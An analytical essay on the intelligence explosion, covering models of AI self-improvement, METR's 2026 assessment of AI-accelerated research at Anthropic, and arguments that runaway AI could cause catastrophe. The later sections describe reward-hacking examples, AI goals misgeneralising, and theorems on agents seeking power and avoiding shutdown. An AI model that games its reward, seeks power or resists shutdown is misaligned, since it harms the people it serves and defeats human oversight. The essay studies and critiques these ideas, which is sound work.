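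They added up guesses of this kind and concluded that software could become 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times as efficient before hitting its limit. The range is so wide that it is barely useful as an estimate, and they describe it as a massive remaining uncertainty. The brain may not follow the same rules as an artificial network, and the largest historical gain they cite is a hundredfold over three years.

Training time also slows self-improvement. The largest training runs last months, which would be too long if software efficiency were doubling every week. But developers could use part of each improvement to shorten runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, they could train a model ten times as large in a third of the time. When Davidson and Houlden added this trade-off to their model of self-improvement, the results hardly changed.

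### Estimating r from the past

While people still do most of the research, r can in principle be estimated by counting how many times software efficiency has doubled for each doubling of human effort. Epoch AI did this for image recognition from 2012 to 2022, measuring effort by the number of researchers in the field. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing systems learn from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

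The model requires a value of r for general-purpose AI on fixed hardware, which none of these figures provides. In its March paper, Forethought adjusted the figures to get a best guess of 1 to 4, then lowered it to 0.5 to 2 to allow for hardware that stops growing. The August paper makes the adjustments one at a time.

| Step | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start with image recognition | The best data available | 1.4 |
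| Multiply by 2 | Efficient training also produces more capable researchers, which are worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Reduce by a quarter | Computing power for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Researchers can no longer pick the easy discoveries that each new scale of hardware opens up | 1.7 |
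| Subtract 0.5 | Progress before full automation uses up some of the remaining improvements | 1.2 |

These are all reasonable things to adjust for, but the sizes of the adjustments are partly guesswork, and the answer depends on them. Without the doubling for more capable researchers, r is about 0.6. With that doubling but without the adjustment for the scale of hardware, r is about 2.1. Forethought allows for this uncertainty by using a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress will accelerate at first.

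More data of the same kind would not help much, because research effort and hardware have grown together. Suppose both doubled over some period while software doubled 1.4 times. If the researchers caused all of the software improvement, r is 1.4, but if the extra hardware caused half of it, r is 0.7. The records fit both explanations. Telling them apart would require a long period in which research effort multiplied while hardware stayed fixed, and the industry has never had one.

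There are smaller problems too. A count of researchers ignores how good they are. Epoch also measured the cost of training a system, while the toy model depends on the cost of running one. Even a perfect measurement would only give r for the past, and r has to fall eventually.

### From r to years of progress

Davidson and Houlden used their estimates to simulate what would happen after AI took over all the research at one company. They imagined replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but progress should speed up by less than that because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to share the hardware. A simple economic model gave a speed-up of 15 times, and survey answers from five AI researchers implied about 10. Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

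They also changed the formula for the time per doubling to

2^(p(1/r − 1)),

where p is the number of times the pace of research doubles when the number of researchers doubles. Their median for p is 0.3. The threshold is still r = 1, but acceleration is much gentler. With r = 2, each doubling now takes 90% as long as the one before, and the whole series takes about ten times as long as the first doubling.

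Forethought reports the results as years of overall AI progress at recent rates. Since it attributes half of recent progress to software and half to hardware, three years of overall progress from software alone requires six years of software progress. The last column below is a rough check that uses the same range of starting speeds but assumes the pace then stays constant, with no feedback.

| Overall progress | Time taken | Chance in the simulation | Chance if the starting pace just continued |
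|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

In the simulations, software will probably make more than three years of progress in one year, mostly because of an assumed jump in speed when AI takes over the research. The feedback loop barely changes those odds, since progress accelerates in some simulations and slows down in others, and the two roughly cancel. Feedback matters much more over shorter periods, doubling the chance of three years of progress in four months.

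Self-improvement also speeds up surprisingly little in the median case. With r at 1.2 and p at 0.3, each doubling takes 97% as long as the last, and r falls below 1 after about a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit.

Davidson and Houlden call their estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It leaves out growth in hardware, which would speed up progress, and pauses for safety checks, which would slow it down. They also think that a year of progress at 30 times the usual pace would require a major change in how AI works. Their view would rule out most older accounts of machines going from human level to far beyond it within hours, but ten years of progress in one year would still leave people very little time to react.

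### When experiments need hardware

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If thinking can't replace those experiments, a million extra researchers will spend most of their time waiting for computers to become available.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing, σ is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of computing to labour. At σ = 0 the two are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. Above 1, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. A standard formula for research output F from computing K and labour L is

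F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and γ is the weight on computing. With equal weights and fixed computing, 900 times as much labour has the following effect.

| σ | Research output after 900 times the labour | Most that any amount of labour could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | the same |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 30 times | no maximum |
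| 2 | 240 times | no maximum |

Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is exactly 1, and a critic could reasonably say this assumes the problem away. If σ is below 1, research output has a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then be possible only if discoveries got easier over time, in which case human researchers could cause one without AI.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each company's ratio of computing to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. They got 2.58, which means that thinking replaces computing easily and an explosion is at least possible.

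Then they changed one assumption. As the best models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them, so the input that matters may be the number of experiments near the size of the best model. With this change, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the case of the left and right shoes.

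The answers differ because the two versions use different prices. One uses the price of a unit of computing, which became much cheaper relative to wages. Companies bought so much more of it that wages shrank as a share of their costs, which looks like replacing people with machines. The other uses the price of an experiment near the size of the best model, which became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

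The second estimate deserves less trust than the first. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of large experiments never changes in their data. Training computing also appears on both sides of the equation, which probably pushes the estimate towards zero whatever the companies were really doing. The first estimate depends on the same assumption, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their data are weak.

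If the number of large experiments really has stayed constant, that is a problem for the bottleneck argument, because software kept improving exponentially during those years. If extra staff can't make up for a shortage of experiments, then the companies' hiring must have contributed nothing to this improvement, and discoveries must not have become harder to find. It seems more likely that the extra people helped.

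Supporters of the explosion hypothesis expect AI researchers to get more out of the same hardware by catching bugs before a run, stopping failed experiments early and testing ideas on small models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. Small experiments would help, but Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. Replacing each large experiment with one a thousandth of the size would give research a single boost. For progress to keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

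### Feedback through the rest of the economy

The models so far hold hardware fixed to test whether software improvements alone could cause an intelligence explosion. But better AI would also help people design chips, and the money it earned would pay for more chips.

In the simple model, suppose every doubling of software efficiency comes with 0.3 doublings of computing power, which companies use to run more AI researchers. The number of researchers then grows by a factor of 2^1.3 with each doubling of efficiency, instead of 2, and the threshold for acceleration falls from r = 1 to r = 1/1.3, or about 0.77. Progress would now accelerate slightly at r = 0.8, where it would have slowed down on fixed hardware.

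In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) built a much more general model, in which research and automation in each sector can make research in the others more productive. It has a technological loop between research sectors and an economic loop in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. "Singularity" here means only that growth in the model becomes infinite at some date. In the real world, the model would stop applying before then.

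This makes an explosion more likely but probably slower, since companies have to build factories and power stations, and six years is much longer than the few months in the sudden scenarios. The result also holds despite bottlenecks only if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough, and much of the disagreement is about whether it will. The economists Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the research on growth, find that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not cause one by itself. Automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research, because machines could then build more machines.

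### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines could reach roughly human intelligence. He questions the claim that they would then improve at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks it is extraordinary and needs much better evidence than its supporters have offered. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting value by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

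Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He suggested that Turing was only somewhat more capable, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad persuasively replies that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. Many people may also have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer, so the example doesn't show that design ability keeps pace with intelligence.

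His general evidence for diminishing returns is weaker than it looks. Good ideas do get harder to find. After adjusting for inflation, American regulators approved over 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. But r already accounts for diminishing returns, so what matters is how steep they are. In his example of computer chips, research effort had to grow eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014 to keep chip capacity doubling every two years. Capacity doubled about 21 times while effort doubled just over four times, which makes r about 5. If chips had been able to do the research and build their own successors, these diminishing returns would have been mild enough for an explosion.

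Thorstad also argues that ability grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly linear improvements in performance. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine with a million times the computing power would be a million times as intelligent, but not a reason to expect progress to slow down. If each doubling of efficiency adds the same number of points to a chess rating, and the doublings come faster and faster, the rating will also rise faster and faster.

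The argument does limit the total gain in efficiency. Davidson and Houlden's range of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ allows only 20 to 53 doublings. If each doubling adds a similar step in ability, the process might produce something far beyond the best human researchers, but not as far beyond them as they are beyond a mouse, which is Chalmers's comparison.

His list of obstacles also includes mines, factories and power supplies, and he points out that a single bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process. This seems right for hardware. A software explosion would avoid most of these obstacles for a while, but its experiments would still need hardware, so how much a bottleneck would slow it depends on the value of σ.

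His conclusion is therefore stronger against the hypothesis he defines than against an intelligence explosion defined as years of progress compressed into months. Someone could agree with him that growth won't continue through many orders of magnitude of intelligence and still expect a few very fast years.

### Chollet's comparison with science

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google who later designed the ARC tests, argued in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* that Good treated intelligence as something inside a single brain, when most of what people can do comes from outside it, including from their bodies, tools, books and other people. No human has ever designed a mind more intelligent than their own. Civilisation might, but it would take generations and billions of brains.

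He also argued that intelligence is always specialised for some environment, so there is no general quantity for a machine to keep increasing. Yudkowsky replied that the environments people care about all belong to one orderly universe. Brains that evolved for life on the savannah were good enough to design rockets. Chalmers's version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence" is less vulnerable to this objection. An AI system would also not have to build up its surroundings from nothing, since it could learn from civilisation's records and work alongside many copies of itself.

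His best argument is that recursive self-improvement already exists and doesn't explode. Science produces better instruments, computers and ways of communicating, which make scientists more productive. Yet he judged that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as it had in the previous 50 years, even though there were far more physicists. He argued that whenever one part of a system improves itself, other parts become bottlenecks.

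The comparison with science is weak because a discovery in physics doesn't produce more physicists, and people still take just as long to raise and train. In the software model, the researchers are AIs, so a discovery that makes AI twice as efficient immediately doubles their number. Science has never had a feedback loop that tight, so its steady progress is little evidence of what would happen with one. But even clever physicists with good tools can spend years waiting for a particle accelerator, and AI researchers without enough hardware might have to wait too.

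## How far AI already speeds up AI research

Most of those models describe a future in which AI does all AI research. In 2026 AI was doing part of that research, and one company, Anthropic, let outsiders measure the effect. METR staff studied the company from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

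This is the best public evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. But the figure is less reliable than it sounds, and doubling the pace of development is not yet an intelligence explosion.

### What METR measured

METR's estimate took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not test the unreleased models itself and did not ask to.

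The most precise figure is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers only errors in each model's score, so it understates the real uncertainty. Ten points near the top of the index may represent more or less ability than ten points lower down, depending on how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about that distribution give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. So the benchmarks alone can't rule out that the pace has hardly changed.

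When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would be a reason to give the 1.4 estimate less weight. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make its later pace look faster by comparison.

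The newest evidence, however, made the acceleration look more real. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic trained three models between July and October that it had not released. These models make it harder to argue that ability jumped once, with Claude Mythos, without a lasting change in the rate of improvement. A sceptic could argue that from the public models alone, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The unreleased models also explain why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic gave in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model.

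METR's wider judgement draws on interviews and internal data as well as benchmarks, and applies only to well-specified tasks. Most of the team, but not all, agreed on a figure of about 2, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The team had started out thinking that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because improvements get harder to find and progress depends so much on computing power. That makes their conclusion a little more credible than if they had expected it.

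Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He may be right, but readers have to trust METR on a question its own staff disagreed about.

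### How much of it AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only 20% without AI. METR calls this guess substantially uncertain and thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no agreed figure, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Another popular explanation for the faster progress is higher spending. The futurist and science fiction writer Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, argues that maintaining the pace takes exponentially more resources. This is a fair point about the underlying rate of progress, much of which comes from bigger computers, but it doesn't explain why progress sped up, because METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. If hardware supplied half of the earlier progress,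 as Forethought assumes, and kept growing at the same rate, everything else would have had to improve three times as fast to double the total. Extra staff, better data or more hardware for experiments could still account for part of that improvement.

Several other figures are much higher than a doubling. In informal Slack polls answered with emoji, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two of METR's reasons, that people put little effort into their answers and that speeding up individual employees is not the same as speeding up the whole company.

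The second reason explains a surprisingly large part of the gap. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the median assumption is that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of software research by 2^0.3. Treating each person as 12 people would then make software progress 12^0.3, or about 2.1, times as fast. If hardware supplied half of the original pace and its contribution is unchanged, overall progress would be about 1.6 times as fast. Given how the polls worked, the exact match with METR's range means little, but staff could be roughly right about their own work while METR is right about the company.

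It is also hard to infer a research speedup from the amount of code written. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He labels this as his opinion and says that others at METR disagree. The estimate depends heavily on how much of the job is coding. In a simple model where coding takes up a fixed share s of a researcher's time, eight times as much code means 8^s times as much research, which is 2.8 times if s is a half and 1.7 times if it is a quarter. The assumption about the new code is also doubtful, since an AI can easily write a long program where a person would have written a short one.

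So far AI has mostly helped people do research rather than doing it alone. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that with AI, people tried far more of the experiments that had not previously seemed worth a day or two of programming. This helps, but the experiments still have to run, and someone has to decide which ones are worth running.

### The companies' own figures

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put this share at 26% in August 2026, up from about 1% earlier in the year. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, which is a weakness, but the error would have to be very large to produce that increase if the real share had not risen.

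The index measures the share of the work that Claude leads, not the speed of research. If that 26% had taken no time and people had done the rest at their old pace, research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74, by Amdahl's law). To double the pace this way, Claude would have to lead half of the work. The index therefore fits what staff told METR, that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

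OpenAI has made similar claims, saying in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and said people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed someone to intervene. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so there is less reason to rely on OpenAI's figures.

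Both companies benefit if investors think their products are starting to improve themselves, which is a good reason to discount their claims about their own research. When METR published, Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could have been the largest ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

But in August, Anthropic's public claim was lower than its private estimate. In its public risk report, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and concluded that the public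 report understated the acceleration overall.

A company that only wanted to impress investors would probably not have done that. Anthropic also has a reason to keep the number down, because its safety policy ties extra obligations to how much AI accelerates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged that they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment that thezvi quotes, saying that on her reading of METR's report and the policy, the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had already been crossed.

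METR (2026) had already reviewed the company's February risk report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey with problems in its sample size and wording, and it neglected the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could do all of the research itself. By the autumn, METR thought that something like this speed-up was happening.

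### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

A doubled pace of research can lead to very different futures. Suppose a company makes one unit of progress in a year, then gets AI tools and makes two units the next year. Suppose also that each increase in pace leads to another increase a year later that is k times as large, where k is the strength of the feedback loop.

| Strength of the loop, k | Progress in each year | What happens |
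|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 | A one-time speed-up |
| 0.5 | 1, 2, 2.5, 2.75, 2.9 | A growing speed-up that levels off at 3 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | A loop that just sustains itself |
| 2 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | A runaway loop |

All four rows start with the same two numbers, which are roughly what METR measured. METR's data are decent evidence that the pace has risen and stayed up, but they can't show which row it will follow next.

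Even a few more years of acceleration might not show that the feedback loop sustains itself, because the pace can also keep rising for other reasons. Companies buy more computers, hire more people and get better at using the AI they already have, and someone would have to separate the loop's effect from all of these. In a July METR note about a new economic model, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham also distinguish how much AI may accelerate AI research from whether the feedback could be strong enough to keep the acceleration going. The condition that r be above 1 applies only when AI does all the research on fixed hardware. Anthropic was a long way from that in October 2026, since people still did or directed most of the work and the company's computing power was still growing.

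METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, which would be more than a one-time speed-up. It also saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computing for training and experiments that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. If that is right, the shortage of hardware for experiments is a less immediate obstacle than critics of the explosion hypothesis expect. But METR is not confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic also redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't examine the part of the evidence that matters most for forecasting an explosion.

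Some senior people in AI already take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously. In September 2026, before METR's assessment, GovAI published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* by Alan Chan, Christoph Winter and many co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They start from the automation index, OpenAI's reports and benchmark trends. They argue that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of people to the mere thousands who work on the most advanced AI, and that this would set off the feedback loop.

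Chan and his co-authors describe the evidence as preliminary and say only that this feedback "could" overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. They are right to be cautious. The company figures show that automation is advancing quickly, which supports the first half of their argument. The figures offer little support for the second half, because a rise from 1% to 26% does not measure how much faster the next generation of models will arrive as a result. Chan and his co-authors want companies to report to policymakers how much they have automated and how fast they are progressing, which would help fill this gap.

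Naam looked at similar data in the same month and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He accepts that AI already helps improve AI, but calculates that this feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He argues that real research is much harder than benchmarks suggest, that gains that look impressive on paper bring sharply diminishing returns, and that better AI may be needed just to maintain the current pace. He sees no sign of runaway acceleration.

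METR's findings count against part of Naam's argument. He wrote without Anthropic's internal data, and it is now hard to maintain that nothing has sped up there. His main claim still stands. Very roughly, a loop that needs to be 5 to 10 times as strong has a k of 0.1 to 0.2. Starting from the same doubling, the pace would level off at 2.1 to 2.25 times the old rate. That is fast progress by any normal standard, and it is compatible with everything METR has published about the past year. Naam says he could be wrong and that the debate needs better data. Anthropic's pace over the next year or two should provide some, since on his estimate it should not rise much above twice the old rate unless something other than the loop is pushing it up.

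## Why a runaway system might cause a catastrophe

An AI system can far exceed people at something without endangering them. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, and nobody is afraid of them. To get from a runaway system to a catastrophe, the classic argument needs four more claims:

1. The system pursues goals, meaning that it picks actions for their expected results.
2. Its goals differ from what people want.
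3. Pursuing those goals gives it a reason to gain power at people's expense.
4. People fail to correct it or stop it in time.

The machine doesn't have to hate anyone. Someone who drains a marsh to build a house has nothing against the frogs.

Advanced AI may not need to pursue goals at all. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed that people could get superhuman work from many separate services, each doing one limited job. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a forum post on these arguments, treats his model as a reason for doubt but says there may be pressure to build agents anyway. Companies had clearly felt that pressure by 2026, since they were running AI agents that plan and act for hours. But the most frightening scenarios require lasting goals, and an agent that works towards a goal for an afternoon may have no goal the next day.

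### Whether a cleverer machine would have better goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that a machine could be highly intelligent without being wise or kind, contrary to what people often assume. His orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, "more or less any level of intelligence" can go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, such as calculating the digits of pi forever or counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He allows small exceptions, such as a mind that badly wants to be stupid and therefore doesn't stay intelligent for long.

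The thesis is only about which minds are possible, not how likely developers are to build a dangerous one. Bostrom added that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be very hard. He also thought a machine with a simple goal like calculating pi would probably be easier to build than one with human-like values. That claim was more plausible when people expected to write an AI's goals by hand. Language models learn a great deal about human values from text, whether or not they act on them.

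The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the case for existential risk uses two different notions of intelligence. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, by one of them, summarises the case as they reconstruct it. Superintelligence is possible and would be out of human control, and it could have almost any goal, so its goal might be incompatible with human existence. They think a machine could only escape control if it had general intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds, including thinking about ethics. But the claim that it could have almost any goal, known as the orthogonality thesis, is about the narrower skill of achieving whatever goal one already has.

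Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligence that plays Go. It is clever enough to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, and perhaps that killing everyone would improve its chances. They ask why its thinking should stop just before it realises that killing everyone is bad.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the machine could consider changing its goal but would have no reason to do it. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It can judge the change only by how many paperclips would result. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. Häggström allows for special cases, such as a stronger AI that offers the machine a mountain of paperclips to switch.

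This answer works well for a machine with one clear, fixed goal. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even that, arguing that an agent that drops a goal doesn't fail at anything it still wants. But an agent that plans ahead can foresee the loss while it still has the goal, so Häggström's mechanism still seems to work. A bigger weakness is that real systems may not have one clear goal. People change their aims without following a single overriding rule, and a machine that learned from people might do the same, as easily for the worse as for the better.

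Häggström also allows that there may be objective moral facts that move anyone who understands them to act on them. Bostrom had anticipated this possibility, and thought a machine might plan brilliantly and still lack whatever ability makes moral facts motivating.

### How training can produce the wrong goals

Training can go wrong in well-known ways. Developers often reward something they can measure in place of what they want. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for keeping the number of visibly dry tomato plants low, and that put a bucket over its head so it couldn't see any. An agent can also learn a goal that fits its training but fails elsewhere. One agent that learned to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

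Thorstad accepts that such errors will happen but doubts that they will be bad enough to cause a catastrophe. A machine that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would technically have the wrong goals. To cause a catastrophe, a machine would have to care far too little about people losing control of their future, or care so much about something else that it outweighed that concern.

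Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, about a famous example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test cancer cures. Asked whether it would do this if it were a superintelligence trying to cure cancer as quickly as possible, GPT-4o said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that modern systems won't misunderstand instructions as crudely as machines in older stories did. It is much weaker evidence about how they will act, because a model that can explain why something is wrong might still do it.

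### Why many goals favour power

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that even AI systems with harmless goals could behave harmfully. He predicted that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, which he defined as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He thought careful design could prevent the harm.

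Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some means are useful for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. For example, a machine whose only goal is to calculate pi can calculate more digits if it has more computers and nobody turns it off.

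He gives plenty of exceptions. Some agents don't benefit enough from intelligence to justify the resources it uses. A young sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a rock to settle on, then digests part of its own brain. Extra resources may also not be worth acquiring if they are hard to get or if strong competitors already hold them. But even a machine with a modest goal might keep acquiring resources. If it wanted exactly 32 paperclips and could get extra resources without giving anything up, it could keep acquiring them to check its count again and again.

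Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a paper they revised in 2021, proved a mathematical version of part of this. They model the agent's world as a finite set of states. The agent's actions move it between states, and each state gives it some reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more. Rewards lose value with time, by a factor γ at each step. The power of a state s is then

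POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V\* is the most reward the agent could collect starting from s. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent gets whatever it does next. E is an average over possible reward functions, and the factor in front puts the result on the scale of a single reward. If the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such numbers.

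The theorem compares actions by the options they leave open. Suppose the options one action leaves open include a copy of all those another leaves open, and the two sets are suitably separate. Then, for any reward function, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among states favour the action with more options as favour the other.

A similar result applies to shutdown if the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. Suppose it can choose to stay forever in any one of 100 states, one of which is shutdown, and each state gives a different reward. Across all the ways to shuffle those rewards among the states, shutdown has the highest reward in only one out of every 100. In the other 99, the agent does best by avoiding shutdown.

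The theorem doesn't prove that AI systems will seek power. It assumes that the agent behaves optimally and can see the true state of its world, and it counts every shuffle equally. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) relaxes the first assumption by extending the results to nearly optimal policies. Turner and colleagues also point out that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, so the actual one isn't a random shuffle. They only conjecture that optimal agents will tend to take resources from others, and say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers anyone else.

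Thorstad's most effective criticism is an example he calls Dreamland. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent can only do things like count sheep and can never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that the agent will tend to go there. Surely this shows that counting states is a poor guide to what a machine will do, rather than that adding such a network is an easy way to make dangerous machines harmless. A supporter of the theorem could say that the shuffles represent uncertainty about which goals training will produce. But developers know something about that, and the goals they train for are very far from random.

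*Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher Gallow, tests the random-goals approach under favourable assumptions. Gallow imagines an ideally rational agent, Sia, whose desires are picked at random. He finds that she is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her desires and give her more choices later. He finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concludes that his results support Bostrom's fears weakly at best.

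Gallow's result depends on treating Sia's desires about different possible worlds as independent. Real desires have more structure. Someone who wants to cure a disease, for example, will prefer nearly all the worlds where they have a good laboratory to the worlds where they don't. Gallow told commenters that his way of assigning probabilities to desires was the assumption to challenge, and asked what they would use instead. Nobody has a good answer, because the answer depends on what training does to real systems.

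### How badly a machine would want power

An agent can find something useful without doing everything possible to get it. Thorstad says money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power but don't usually destroy all their competitors. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and claims that a truly intelligent agent would need to balance many values to cope with an unpredictable world. That may be true of animals, but it seems optimistic to assume that a machine's values would include human welfare.

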